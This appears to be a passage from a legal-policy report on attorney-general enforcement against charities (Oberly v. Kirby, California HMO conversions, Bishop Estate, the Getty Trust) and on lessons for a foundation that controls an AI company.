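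The directors therefore had the burden of proving entire fairness. The trial judge dismissed the case after five days of the plaintiffs' evidence, so the directors never had to call a witness. He remarked on the attorney general's "complete failure of proof". Oberly objected that this put the burden on the wrong side. The Supreme Court saw some merit in the objection but upheld the dismissal, because Oberly's own evidence had shown that the exchange was fair and so met the directors' burden.

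### How the court judged the price

On fair dealing, the court was satisfied that Weyher had bargained hard. Merrill Lynch at first had authority to buy only at a discount and had to go back to Alleghany for new instructions. The directors did not have to look for other buyers, because they already had good reason to think the alternatives were worse.

The court compared Alleghany's offer, which was the market price, with the foundation's other ways of selling the shares. To sell on the open market, the foundation would have had to pay to register them, and selling more than a million shares when only about two and a half to three million traded publicly would have driven the price down. A private buyer could not have resold the shares for two years and would have demanded a discount. Alleghany's offer was better than either alternative, and the court held that any price above the next best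 alternative "must be considered fair". It did not require an investment bank's opinion, which it thought would have been expensive and would not have changed the conclusion.

Oberly's best argument was that a fair price would have given the foundation part of the roughly $26 million in tax that Alleghany saved. The court answered that Congress had given the tax benefit to the company alone, and that the shares should be valued by what they were worth to the foundation, not to Alleghany.

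This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Alleghany could not get the tax saving without the foundation's shares, so an independent negotiator would have tried to get part of it. Any part the foundation did not get stayed with a company whose stock its directors owned. The court noted that Weyher had used the tax saving as leverage to move Alleghany from a discount to the market price. But under the court's stated test, a much smaller concession would also have been fair.

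Oberly also pointed to a premium that Alleghany had paid in 1981 to buy back another large block. The court explained that a large block sells at a premium only when its size gives the owner an advantage, such as control of the company, or when the company's directors see the owner as a threat. This reasoning helped the Kirbys, but it would count against directors who sold a controlling stake at the ordinary market price.

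### The attorney general's part

Oberly complained that flexible standards would leave the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that even a complete ban on conflicted deals would need someone to enforce it. This is true, but a ban would be much cheaper to enforce because the attorney general would have to prove only the conflict, without arguing about what the shares were worth. The court added that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal effectively ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

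Oberly also lost on how the foundation's shares were voted. Fred had voted them to elect himself to the boards of Alleghany, American Express, Woolworth and Pittston. The court knew of no authority that stopped a charity from voting its shares as its directors chose, unless this threatened or harmed the charity. A foundation's directors may therefore put themselves on the board of a company it owns, and an overlap like the one between OpenAI's two boards is not by itself a breach.

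The court was more helpful to attorneys general on remedies. It said that stockholders should generally decide whether a director of a business is fit to serve, but that courts have the power and the duty to remove a disloyal director of a charity, particularly if the people who elect that director are close associates. Approving an unfair deal would raise serious doubt about the director's fitness.

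### A foundation with directors on both boards

Suppose a Delaware foundation owns special voting shares that give it control of an AI company. Five of the foundation's seven directors also sit on the company's board and own company stock. The company offers to exchange the special shares for a larger number of ordinary ones.

If all seven directors vote for the exchange and the attorney general sues, the directors must prove entire fairness. They would have to explain who negotiated for the foundation, what that person knew about the company's value and what else the foundation could have done with its shares, including keeping them. They would also have to show that the price included payment for control. Leaving the room when the company's board voted would not help the five, because the conflict that matters is on the foundation's side. They would have a better argument if they owned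 no stock, but the Kirby opinion treated a seat on the other board as a possible motive in itself.

The two remaining directors could instead form a committee, hire their own advisers and negotiate with real power to refuse. If they approved the exchange, the burden of proof would move to the attorney general. The court said it would still examine a charity committee's approval more closely than a company's, but did not decide how much more. At a minimum, the attorney general could argue that giving up control posed a clear threat to the foundation's purpose, which neither a committee nor a good price could cure.

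The court did not regard the Kirby exchange as a sale of substantially all the foundation's assets, because the foundation was in the "business" of holding investments and giving away the profits, and one portfolio served that purpose as well as another. The directors might cite this ruling, since the Kirby exchange was even larger in proportion to the foundation's assets, but the court's reasoning would not easily apply to a foundation that owns shares in order to steer a company.

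### Are foundation directors too free?

*Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mead and Pollack, 2016) describes a long debate among scholars and courts about how far judges should defer to nonprofit directors. Critics of deference can point out that a charity has no stockholders to vote out its board, so if judges defer to the board, hardly anyone is left to check it.

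The Kirby case gives this criticism some support. The court agreed that Fred had broken the foundation's certificate for eleven years by failing to appoint more members, but held that it was too late to remedy this. It assumed that his family's control was now entrenched but found no breach of duty in that, since he owed his duties to the foundation and not to his siblings. The court was impressed that under his management the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its yearly grants from $200,000 to $8 million, though part of that growth came from his father's bequest.

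The usual reply is that fairness review still constrains directors when they are most tempted to put their own interests first. A director who profits from a deal loses the presumption of good faith, has to defend the process as well as the price, and may be removed. An absolute ban on such deals could also harm the charity. The Kirby foundation's best buyer was the company its directors had a stake in, so a ban would probably have cost the foundation money.

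The reply is persuasive for deals in which directors stand to gain financially. It does not help much when directors simply neglect the charity's mission, because the business judgment rule usually still protects them.

### Later Delaware law

The Delaware Court of Chancery relied on *Oberly* in *Bishop Macram Max Gassis, et al. v. Neil Corkery, et al* (2014). The bishop was the public face of a charity for the people of Sudan, and its other directors had planned for years to ease him out. He argued that his name was essential to fundraising, so removing him breached their duties. The judge held that the directors owed their duties to the beneficiaries in Sudan, not to a fellow director. Weighing the loss of the bishop's name against the trouble of keeping him was an ordinary business decision, even though the directors' conduct had been "far from transparent".

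The bishop also suggested that his colleagues wanted to abandon the charity's purpose of helping people in the Nuba Mountains. The judge found little support for this, partly because the certificate said the charity's purpose included such help but was not limited to it.

Control over a charity still depends on its governing documents. In *Rainbow Mountain v. Begeman* (2025), another dispute within a family charity, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that relatives had not validly removed a disfavoured sibling or amended the certificate. It ordered the members to meet and elect a board under a magistrate's supervision.

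The legislature has made two relevant changes to section 144. In 2010 it extended the section to corporations without stock, but it did not let a vote of a nonprofit's members protect a conflicted deal. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher note in *New Day for Nonstock Corporations* (2011) that this exclusion matches the Kirby decision, and that the amendments were not meant to alter directors' fiduciary duties.

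The 2025 changes are more troublesome for attorneys general. Following one of the approved procedures now protects a company from both damages and equitable relief (court orders such as an injunction). Most deals with a controlling stockholder qualify if an independent committee of at least two directors approves them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (2025). The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

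It is unclear how far this protects a charity's directors. The provision that applies section 144 to nonprofits still excludes only the members' vote, so a board could argue that approval by its disinterested directors now bars the attorney general's suit altogether. The attorney general's best answer is that the closer review promised in *Oberly* is based on the limits of a charity's powers, and that a law excusing conflicts of interest does not allow a charity to give up its purpose.

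## Health Net and Blue Cross of California: pricing a charity's business at conversion

Alleghany's shares traded on a stock exchange, so the court in the Kirby case had a market price to start from. A business run by a charity has no such price, because nobody can buy shares in a nonprofit. If the business converts to for-profit ownership, someone must estimate what the charity should get for it, and the managers who know the business best often hope to own it. The process went badly in California when its nonprofit health insurers converted in the 1980s and 1990s.

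### Why the plans converted and what they owed

Most of these insurers were health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care through selected doctors and hospitals for a flat fee. Many had started as nonprofits because state laws at first banned for-profit HMOs and a 1973 federal law gave grants only to nonprofit ones. By the mid-1980s nearly every state had lifted its ban. Federal cuts in payments for medical care were also straining the plans' finances, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise money. Health Net, California's second-largest HMO, lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* that he had had no investors to turn to.

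Managers also stood to gain personally from conversions. A director of Consumers Union, which published *Consumer Reports* and was the main critic of underpriced conversions, doubted in a 1996 article in The American Prospect that health nonprofits were short of capital. She pointed to executive pay as a motive instead. In 1994 the chief executive of Health Net's for-profit successor made $8.8 million, while the chairman of Kaiser Permanente, a larger plan that stayed nonprofit, had a salary of $803,000.

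California allowed a nonprofit HMO to convert to for-profit status if it gave a charity an amount equal to its fair market value. This rule follows from the principle that a charity's assets must stay in charitable use.

In practice the charities got very little. Inland Health Plan in San Bernardino valued itself at $165,000 in 1985, when its yearly revenue was $18 million, according to a lawsuit by several doctors. The state raised the figure to $562,000. Inland's managers and some other investors then bought the stock for $15,000, the doctors alleged, and a year later the business sold for $37.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan* described the same pattern at two other HMOs. Some valuations counted only tangible property, although an HMO's most valuable assets may be its name, its contracts with doctors and its subscriber list.

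### Why the attorney general could not intervene

The Department of Corporations, a state agency that regulated securities and lenders as well as HMOs, had to approve each conversion. It had no valuation guidelines of its own, and by 1991 it had approved 28 conversions.

Attorney General John Van de Kamp, who also opposed the Buck petition, tried to challenge the conversion of FHP, an HMO in Fountain Valley. FHP converted in 1985 by giving $38.6 million to a foundation. Less than a year later, it was valued at $150 million when it listed on the stock market, and its executives held 76% of the shares. Van de Kamp demanded another $80 million for charity. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rules State Can't Force FHP Officers to Make Larger Donation* reported that Judge Edward Ross dismissed the case because the legislature had made the Department of Corporations responsible for HMOs. Van de Kamp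 appealed, but his office did not win the power back in the California Court of Appeal's *Van de Kamp v. Gumbiner* (1990). When the Health Net dispute began the next year, a deputy attorney general said the office would stay out of it because "the court ruled we don't have jurisdiction."

The attorney general generally represents a charity's beneficiaries, but a legislature can give that job to a specialised regulator whose other duties may have little to do with charity.

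### Health Net's price

In March 1991 Health Net filed a conversion plan with the department without announcing it. Thirty-two managers, led by Greaves, would put in $1.5 million and acquire the company. The accounting firm Ernst & Young valued it at $108 million, which Health Net would pay to a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation. Health Net would pay only $15 million in cash at the start and the rest from its earnings over 15 years, so the charity was in effect lending the managers most of the price of its own business.

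After the plan became public, Pacific Mutual, a life insurer, offered $135 million, and Qual-Med, a much smaller HMO operator from Colorado, offered $300 million. Blue Cross of California and Humana also bid. Health Net raised its own figure to $127 million and rejected the outside offers, arguing that they would load it with debt and so harm its service and its payments to doctors. It may have been right, but managers who wanted to buy the company themselves dominated its board.

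Thomas Sayles, who had become commissioner of corporations in June 1991, made the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *HMO May Be in Shape to Go Public* (1992) reported the terms he announced on 6 February 1992. The foundation would get $75 million at once, another $225 million with interest over 15 years, and 80% of the equity in Health Net's new parent company. The managers would still pay $1.5 million, but for 20% of the equity and all the votes, and they could not sell for five years.

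Qual-Med sued to overturn the decision. It said in court papers that the state's own adviser, the investment bank Bear Stearns, had valued Health Net at $400 million and the managers' stake at $28 million (Los Angeles Times, *Health Net Is Still Enmeshed in Court Battles*, 1993). Sayles replied that the transaction was "clearly" fair.

By April 1996 the managers' shares were worth about $315 million, and the foundation's assets stood at between $800 million and $900 million. These figures exaggerate the error of 1992, because Health Net had since merged with Qual-Med, which had earlier pursued it. A better comparison comes from March 1992, a month after the approval, when an analyst at the brokerage Dean Witter estimated that the stock market would value Health Net at about $640 million and called this conservative. The price the managers had paid for their shares implied that all of the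 equity was worth $7.5 million.

### How a low valuation moves wealth to insiders

The table compares the managers' revised 1991 plan with the terms Sayles approved, assuming Health Net was worth $400 million, as Bear Stearns reportedly thought. For simplicity, it counts later payments at face value and leaves out the $1.5 million the managers paid in both cases.

| | 1991 plan | 1992 terms |
|---|---|---|
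| Value of the business | $400 million | $400 million |
| Fixed payments to the foundation | $127 million | $300 million |
| Equity left after those payments | $273 million | $100 million |
| Foundation's share of the equity | none | $80 million |
| Managers' share of the equity | $273 million | $20 million |
| Foundation's total | $127 million | $380 million |

Under the 1991 plan, every dollar of undervaluation went to the managers. The 1992 terms gave the foundation 80% of any value above the fixed payments, so each dollar of undervaluation cost it 20 cents. If the business was worth $640 million, the managers would have gained $513 million under the first plan and $68 million under the second.

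The most useful lesson of the Health Net case is that regulators are unlikely to price an unlisted business correctly, however many consultants they hire, but a charity that keeps a large share of the equity does not depend on an accurate valuation.

But the equity Sayles secured for the foundation had no votes, so it did not carry the control premium that the Kirby court had recognised, the extra price buyers pay for a controlling block. The managers got control of Health Net with a fifth of the equity, which may partly explain why Bear Stearns valued their stake at $28 million rather than $20 million.

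The foundation also could not easily sell to a buyer who would pay for control. Qual-Med made offers of up to $440 million, including one to the foundation for its shares. Health Net and the foundation refused, largely because Sayles had restricted when and how they could sell. Sayles was content for the managers to profit because the foundation's investment would rise four times as much as theirs. That view is reasonable if the managers were the right people to run the company, but he had not made them compete for it.

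### Blue Cross of California and WellPoint

Blue Cross of California, one of the losing bidders for Health Net, tried to avoid the full-value rule. It proposed to move about 90% of its assets into a new for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, and remain a nonprofit holding most of WellPoint's stock. It called this a "restructuring" and argued that the rule applied only when an entire nonprofit became a for-profit business. The Department of Corporations approved the plan in December 1992. In January 1993 Blue Cross raised $517 million by selling 19.6% of WellPoint to the public, and no foundation received anything.

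The managers did not get rich from this step. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Blue Cross had wanted a stock option plan for them but dropped it after talks with the department. The objection to the step was that a charity now owned a very valuable commercial company and did little charity with it. Phil Isenberg, a state legislator, had obtained a promise of at least $5 million a year in donations for 20 years. By May 1994 Blue Cross's 80% stake was worth $2.4 billion, so the promised donations came to about 0.2% of the stake a year, while a private foundation generally has to pay out about 5%.

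Gary Mendoza, who succeeded Sayles, reopened the matter in August 1993. In the spring of 1994 he asked Blue Cross to donate at least $100 million that year and to give at least 40% of its WellPoint stock to a new foundation. He told the directors that no shareholder would accept the return they were offering the public. Blue Cross offered shares worth $363 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994). Consumers Union answered that Blue Cross had no right to keep the rest.

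In September 1994 Blue Cross agreed to commit everything, but to an organisation that its own directors would run and that could spend money on election campaigns. Consumer groups objected, and doctors and trade unions later joined them. The final settlement took until 1996. Blue Cross distributed all of its assets, over $3.2 billion according to Consumer Reports (2013), to two foundations:

- The California Endowment was an ordinary 501(c)(3) charity, and most of its directors were new and independent.
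- The California HealthCare Foundation used section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, a looser category for social welfare groups. Former Blue Cross directors held most of its board seats. Its charter barred it from politics and lobbying and imposed the stricter conflict-of-interest rules of a 501(c)(3), and only the attorney general could approve a change to those limits.

Sullivan's *Foundation*, in the *Los Angeles Business Journal*, put the combined endowment of the HealthCare Foundation and the Endowment at $3 billion. The HealthCare Foundation received the WellPoint shares, but the Endowment was eventually to have more than $2 billion, according to *The American Prospect*.

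WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, later told Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that "the charitable interests were the beneficiaries of our good performance." The charity owned the business that had done well, so that success was no reason to give the charity less.

### What later statutes changed

A 1995 California law, modelled on the Blue Cross settlement, set rules for later health plan conversions. The Health and Safety Code now covers nonprofit plans that "restructure" as well as those that convert, which addresses the argument Blue Cross made in 1992. Before approving a conversion, the state's director of managed health care must find that the plan's fair market value "is set aside for appropriate charitable purposes" (statute text on FindLaw).

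A 1996 law gave California's attorney general the power to refuse consent when a nonprofit wants to sell a hospital or similar facility to a for-profit buyer. The California Attorney General's *Corporations Code* page lists what the office considers, including whether the price is fair, whether any private person will profit improperly, whether the parties have done anything to push the value down, and whether the planned use of the proceeds fits the charitable trust. Fair market value means the most likely price in an open, competitive market, with enough time to find buyers. The managers' plan for Health Net probably would not have met that definition.

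An attorney general with jurisdiction does not always defend the charity's interests. When Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield converted in New York, the legislature made the state itself the main beneficiary of the proceeds. In *The Common Law Power of the Legislature*, Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) argued that the legislature had no power to do this, and criticised the attorney general for defending the state instead of the public's interest in the charitable assets.

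### How a foundation held 80% of a listed insurer

The HealthCare Foundation owned 80.4% of WellPoint after the merger that completed the conversion in May 1996. Federal tax law helps explain why a 501(c)(4) organisation held the shares, because the tax that pushed the Kirby foundation to sell does not apply to such organisations. According to the IRS, that tax starts at 10% of the value of a private foundation's excess holding and rises to 200% if the foundation still has not sold.

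The foundation had very little say in how WellPoint was run because the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which licenses the Blue Cross name, required its licensees to be independent of any single economic interest. The association normally barred any shareholder from holding more than about 5% of the votes. Its *California Blue Cross License Addendum* (1997) made an exception for the foundation on strict conditions. If the parties broke any of them, WellPoint would lose the name, in most cases within ten days of learning of the breach.

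Two contracts put the conditions into effect. WellPoint Health Networks' *Amended and Restated Voting Agreement* (1997) required the foundation to vote for the nominees of WellPoint's board and its nominating groups. The foundation could not propose directors, call a special meeting or buy more shares. Unless the board agreed, the foundation also had to vote against any change to the bylaws and against removing a director, except for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority.

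The second contract moved shares into a voting trust, in which a trustee casts the votes and the owner keeps the economic benefit. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) let the foundation keep shares with up to 50% of the votes outside the trust until May 1999, 20% until May 2001, and about 5% after that. The trustee, Wilmington Trust Company, had to support the board's nominees. On most other questions, it split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

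This timetable did not force the foundation to sell, since it could leave shares in the trust and collect the dividends. But it had little reason to keep votes it could not use, and selling let it diversify its investments. Its stake had fallen to 43% by June 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998) reported that in April 1998 the foundation planned to sell another 7 million shares for about $470 million, which would leave it with 33%. WellPoint Health Networks' *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997) limited when the foundation could sell. The company had the right to buy the shares first at a recent average price. Otherwise the foundation could demand one public offering a year, of at least $75 million.

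The association also protected the foundation from state control, since WellPoint could lose its licence if any state authority gained power over the foundation's affairs, apart from the attorney general's customary powers and some promises already made to the Department of Corporations. Most of the foundation's directors had to be former Blue Cross directors until 2001, although the California HealthCare Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to the Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* relaxed this requirement in 1998. If the former directors lost their majority, the foundation had to put more of its shares into the trust sooner.

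Under these terms, nobody else could hold more than 5% of WellPoint's votes, so the foundation could never sell its block to a buyer who would pay extra for control. A 20% premium on a $2.4 billion stake, for example, would have been $480 million. WellPoint's existing directors kept control without paying for it. The foundation accepted the terms because it thought the Blue Cross name contributed substantially to WellPoint's value, and it was probably right.

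### What carries over to AI companies

The California cases are a good guide to pricing an AI business that a charity owns. Insiders' first figures deserve suspicion. Health Net's was about a quarter of what the state's adviser reportedly thought the company was worth, and Blue Cross's promise of $100 million became more than $3 billion. Outside bids are useful evidence of value even if the charity rejects them, and keeping shares in the business protects the charity if the valuation is wrong. OpenAI's nonprofit also took shares in the new company, though people still dispute whether it received enough.

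The cases are a poor guide to questions of control, because the full-value rule rests on the assumption that a charity can do its work with money alone. That assumption was reasonable for health insurance. A foundation with $3 billion can pay for clinics and public health programmes, and other insurers can cover the old members. Even so, conversion may have made care worse. In 1995, according to The American Prospect, Blue Cross's newly for-profit plan spent 73% of its revenue on health care, while Kaiser spent almost 97%. The two organisations were very different, so the gap does not prove that conversion harmed care, but if it did, a fair price would not have made up for the harm.

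The problem is much larger for a charity whose purpose includes steering a technology. Suppose its shares let it stop the release of a dangerous AI model. A buyer will pay for the profits that control can bring, and the highest bidder may be the one least willing to stop a release. An auction would then get the charity a high price but defeat its purpose. Health Net argued in 1991 for refusing higher bids because the buyers would run the business worse. That argument was self-serving, but the directors of an AI charity might make it in good faith.

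The WellPoint contracts left the HealthCare Foundation with most of the economic value and almost no influence. That suited a foundation that existed to make grants, but a charity that needs influence over the company needs close to the opposite. An attorney general who wants to know whether voting power like that of the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares is real has to read the company's commercial contracts as well as its charter, because a trademark licence took away most of the HealthCare Foundation's votes.

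## Bishop Estate, the Getty Trust and the record of enforcement against large foundations

It takes lawyers and accountants to read a foundation's contracts and accounts, and most states employ very few of them to supervise charities. The best count is in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016) by Lott, Boris and colleagues, a joint project of Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The report covers the charity laws of 56 states and territories and draws on a survey of charity offices in 2013 and 2014 and interviews with officials at 39 of them. Offices in 47 or 48 jurisdictions answered the survey, depending on the question, and together they had about 355 staff, including accountants, investigators and support staff.

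| Full-time posts for charity oversight | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 9 | 19% |

These 355 people oversaw roughly a million charities, or nearly 3,000 each. The charities that filed federal returns in those years had more than $3 trillion in assets, or over $8 billion per regulator. Just over half of the offices reported the same staffing as at the start of the 2008 recession, though Lott and colleagues remark that the numbers could hardly have gone much lower.

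More recent comparisons mostly cover rules. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Report on State Charity Regulation Touches Off Debate* describes an index, led by Lott, that scores the states on more than 40 regulatory variables. Such scores are a poor substitute for a count of staff, because a strict statute may have little effect if nobody has time to enforce it.

California is one of the better-equipped states. According to an undated summary on the Nonprofit Law Blog, its charity registry alone has more than 50 staff, and according to material from the California State Senate, the state also has a separate unit of lawyers and auditors in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Even so, Oakland Voices, a local news site, found that nearly one in five online donation platforms was not complying with the state's registration and reporting law. Delaware's staffing is harder to find because the Columbia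 and Urban Institute team promised the offices confidentiality.

Few states require charities to report the events that matter most for a foundation's purpose. Of 44 attorney general offices, 43% required notice of a merger and 36% required notice of a sale of assets. Only 14% required notice when a charity amended its articles of incorporation, which is how a board would normally change the charity's stated purpose.

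### Bishop Estate's wealth and its trustees

In the 1990s Hawaii had one of the richest charities in the country but almost no system for supervising charities. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last direct descendant of King Kamehameha I, left about a tenth of Hawaii's land in trust in 1884 to found and support the Kamehameha Schools, which educate children of native Hawaiian ancestry. Kamehameha Schools' *Report on Educational & Financial Activities* put the fair value of the trust's assets at $5.9 billion in June 1999.

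Part of that wealth was a stake in the investment bank Goldman Sachs. While Goldman was a private partnership, Bishop Estate owned a 9.5% interest as a limited partner, which gave it a share of the profits but no part in running the firm. When Goldman went public in 1999, the estate sold some of its shares for a gain of $303 million and kept 5% of the company, worth about $1.35 billion that June.

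The stake also awkwardly connected the estate to Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary and a former head of Goldman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shaken Trust*, he paid the estate roughly $100,000 a year to protect him against changes in the value of his own interest in Goldman. Because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, is part of the Treasury, he stayed out of its decisions about the estate.

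Five trustees ran the estate. The princess's will asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to choose them, and by the 1990s the job had become one of the best-paid in the state. Hawaiian law let the trustees share commissions of up to 2% of the estate's revenues. They waived part of this, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* (1999) reported that each received $844,600 in the year to June 1997 and more than $1 million the following year.

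In August 1997 five prominent citizens, among them a federal judge, a retired state appeal judge and a law professor, made the case against the trustees in a newspaper essay, *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997). The essay argued that politics decided who became a trustee. Among the trustees, Henry Peters was a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, Richard Wong was a former president of its Senate, and Gerard Jervis had sat on the commission that nominated the justices.

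The essay also described conflicts of interest. In 1989 trustees invested more than $2 million of their own money alongside the estate in a Texas methane gas venture. The estate's investment grew to $85 million, but its lawyer expected to recover $20 million at most. In another deal, the estate sold a golf course to the club's members, and Peters, who was a member, negotiated for the buyers. He said this was proper because he had withdrawn from the estate's side. Trustees have much less room to defend such deals as fair than the directors in the Kirby case had.

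Officials had known about some of the problems for years. The probate court supervised the trust and appointed a "master" each year to review its accounts. Masters called for a long-term plan in 1992, 1993 and 1995, but the trustees never adopted one. In 1990 a deputy attorney general warned in a letter that lobbying to protect the trustees' commissions could breach their duty of loyalty. The estate later paid a Washington law firm millions of dollars, mostly to lobby against a federal law that penalises excessive pay at charities. King and colleagues wrote that no attorney general of Hawaii had ever sued to sanction or remove a trustee.

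### The attorney general's investigation

Students, parents and teachers had begun protesting in the spring of 1997, chiefly against the trustee Lokelani Lindsey, whom they accused of undermining the schools' popular president. The essay extended the complaint to the whole board. Three days after it appeared, Governor Ben Cayetano ordered the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. Wong, the trustees' chairman, then replied in *This trust is not broken* (1997), warning against letting personal or political agendas influence the outcome.

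Bronster reported back on 29 August, in a letter that the Honolulu Star-Bulletin published as *Bronster releases preliminary report* (1997). Hawaii had no statute on the attorney general's powers over charitable trusts, so she relied on common law for authority to supervise the estate and on a general investigations statute to demand documents and testimony. She found credible allegations that a trustee may have breached fiduciary duties in specific instances.

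Her letter noted two other ways to enforce a charitable trust in Hawaii. A trustee could sue fellow trustees. The state's Supreme Court had also let members of the public sue in a dispute over Kapiolani Park in Honolulu, because the attorney general had abused his office. The Kapiolani decision is a rare exception to the rule that leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

By October 1998 Bronster was asking the probate court to remove trustees, as the Chronicle reported in *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate*. The work strained the small state's resources. Her department told lawmakers that it needed outside specialists in accounting, white-collar crime and trust administration, and that more than ten private law firms were working for the other side. A grand jury also indicted Wong and Peters over alleged kickbacks in a land deal. Both men denied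 the charges, which the courts later dismissed.

Two trustees, Oswald Stender and Jervis, went to court to remove their co-trustee Lindsey, and on 6 May 1999 a judge removed her permanently. Daysog (1999) reported in *'End of the line'* that the judge found she had misappropriated trust assets, mismanaged the schools and intimidated teachers and students. Lindsey denied wrongdoing and appealed.

### The tax authority's ultimatum

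Pressure from the IRS led to the departure of the rest of the board. The agency had begun an audit in 1995 and presented its first findings in January 1999. It objected to the trustees' pay and personal expenses, and to their expansion of the estate's commercial business to the detriment of education. It proposed to revoke the trust's tax exemption. Daysog reported that revocation could have cost the estate nearly $1 billion.

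Probate judge Kevin Chang saw that the trustees had a conflict of interest in these talks, since the IRS was questioning their pay. In February he appointed five other people to negotiate for the estate. In April the IRS told the negotiators it would settle only if all five trustees left permanently. On 7 May Chang accepted Stender's resignation and temporarily removed the other four. He blamed the four for "inaction and indifference", and they had also missed his deadline for hiring a chief executive.

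None of the trustees returned. Jervis resigned in August, and the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported that he gave the IRS threat as his reason. Peters, Wong and Lindsey resigned in December. Bronster's petition had been before the court for about seven months when Chang acted, but the IRS got its result within weeks of its ultimatum. *Legacy Betrayed* (2006), a later article in the same newspaper, credited the trustees' departure to Hawaiian outrage and the IRS. This slightly understates the role of the state, whose investigation kept pressure on the trustees for almost two years, but the IRS had a more powerful threat.

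The threat was powerful because carrying it out would have hurt the charity. The schools would have paid the tax, and the trustees might have kept their jobs. N. Jerold Cohen, a former IRS chief counsel who had advised the trustees, told the Chronicle that Chang had given them less than a week to respond and that the whole charitable world should be alarmed. Bruce Hopkins, a nonprofit lawyer with no part in the case, thought charities should applaud. Cohen has a point about the speed, since a court should not normally remove trustees before they have had a proper chance to answer. But these removals were temporary, and the trustees had already defied a court order.

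The final agreement with the IRS in February 2000 let the estate keep its tax exemption. It barred the trustees from managing the estate day to day, and barred the estate from hiring politicians or officials within three years of their leaving office. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000), the estate paid $13.4 million in back taxes and interest, and expected its for-profit units to pay about $46 million more. The interim trustees each earned $15,000 a month, less than a fifth of their predecessors' pay.

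The state also claimed tens of millions of dollars from the former trustees for the damage they had done. The Chronicle's *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii* describes a proposed settlement under which an insurer would pay $25 million. About $14 million would go to the schools, $1.3 million to the state for its costs, and most of the rest to lawyers. The schools' share was much less than they and their subsidiaries owed in tax, although some of that tax may have been unrelated to the trustees' misconduct.

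### The vote against Bronster

Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general, and the Senate must confirm each term. On 28 April 1999, before the trustees lost their jobs, the Senate rejected Bronster for a second term by 14 votes to 11. Gima's report that day, *Senate ousts Bronster* (1999), ran alongside the news that the IRS had told the trustees to resign.

The estate's friends may have punished Bronster. One senator who voted against her, Marshall Ige, was himself part of the investigation. Bronster's office alleged that the estate had paid off $18,261 of his campaign debts through false bills. Cayetano said the public employees' union was lobbying against her, and hinted that there were other pressures too.

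But the opponents gave other reasons, some of them plausible. Matsuura (1999), in *A senator's vote against Bronster*, said inaction in Bronster's office had held up work across the state government. Other senators complained of slow legal opinions and poor support for special-education teachers. The Senate was also fighting over its own leadership and rejected the governor's budget director the same day. The Senate's president, Norman Mizuguchi, called the idea that the estate had influenced the vote "absurd", according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999). Ige's vote was not decisive, since Bronster would have fallen short without it.

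The evidence does not settle why she lost, but an attorney general in another state would have noticed that the official who took on Hawaii's most powerful charity was out of office within two years. The investigation continued without her. In a 2017 press release, *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight*, the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General said the scandal had led it to set up a permanent group to regulate charities.

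### The Getty Trust inquiry

California had far more experience and staff when it investigated the J. Paul Getty Trust, the Los Angeles art foundation that runs the Getty Museum. The Los Angeles Times gave the trust's size as $5.5 billion in one article and $10 billion in another. Attorney General Bill Lockyer opened the inquiry in July 2005 after the newspaper reported that the trust's president, Barry Munitz, was living lavishly at its expense. Munitz resigned in February 2006. He agreed to pay the trust $250,000 and gave up more than $2 million in benefits.

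Lockyer announced his findings on 2 October 2006 in a press release, *Attorney General Lockyer Issues Report Criticizing Getty Trustees, Former President Munitz* (2006). Lockyer found that Munitz had broken the law by having employees run his personal errands. The trustees had improperly let the trust pay for Munitz's wife's travel and had spent more than $21,500 on art as gifts for retiring trustees, who were supposed to serve without pay. The report also criticised first-class flights and fees paid to a graduate student who had not done enough work to earn them.

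Lockyer's office found nothing unlawful in the larger transactions. It concluded that Munitz's pay was reasonable, that the trust had sold land to the developer Eli Broad at a fair price, and that the trustees had discretion to pay a departing museum director $3 million. It found no evidence of fraud, because the trust had authorised the payments to Munitz and he had not lied to get them.

The office could have asked for civil penalties or the removal of trustees but took no enforcement action. It reasoned that the trust had recovered more than it had lost and had already reformed its rules. Lockyer did appoint an independent monitor, which no California attorney general had done before in a charitable trust case. The monitor was John Van de Kamp, the former attorney general who had opposed the Buck petition and challenged the FHP conversion. For two fiscal years, he was to review the trust's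 progress and advise the office on whether the trust was keeping to the reforms.

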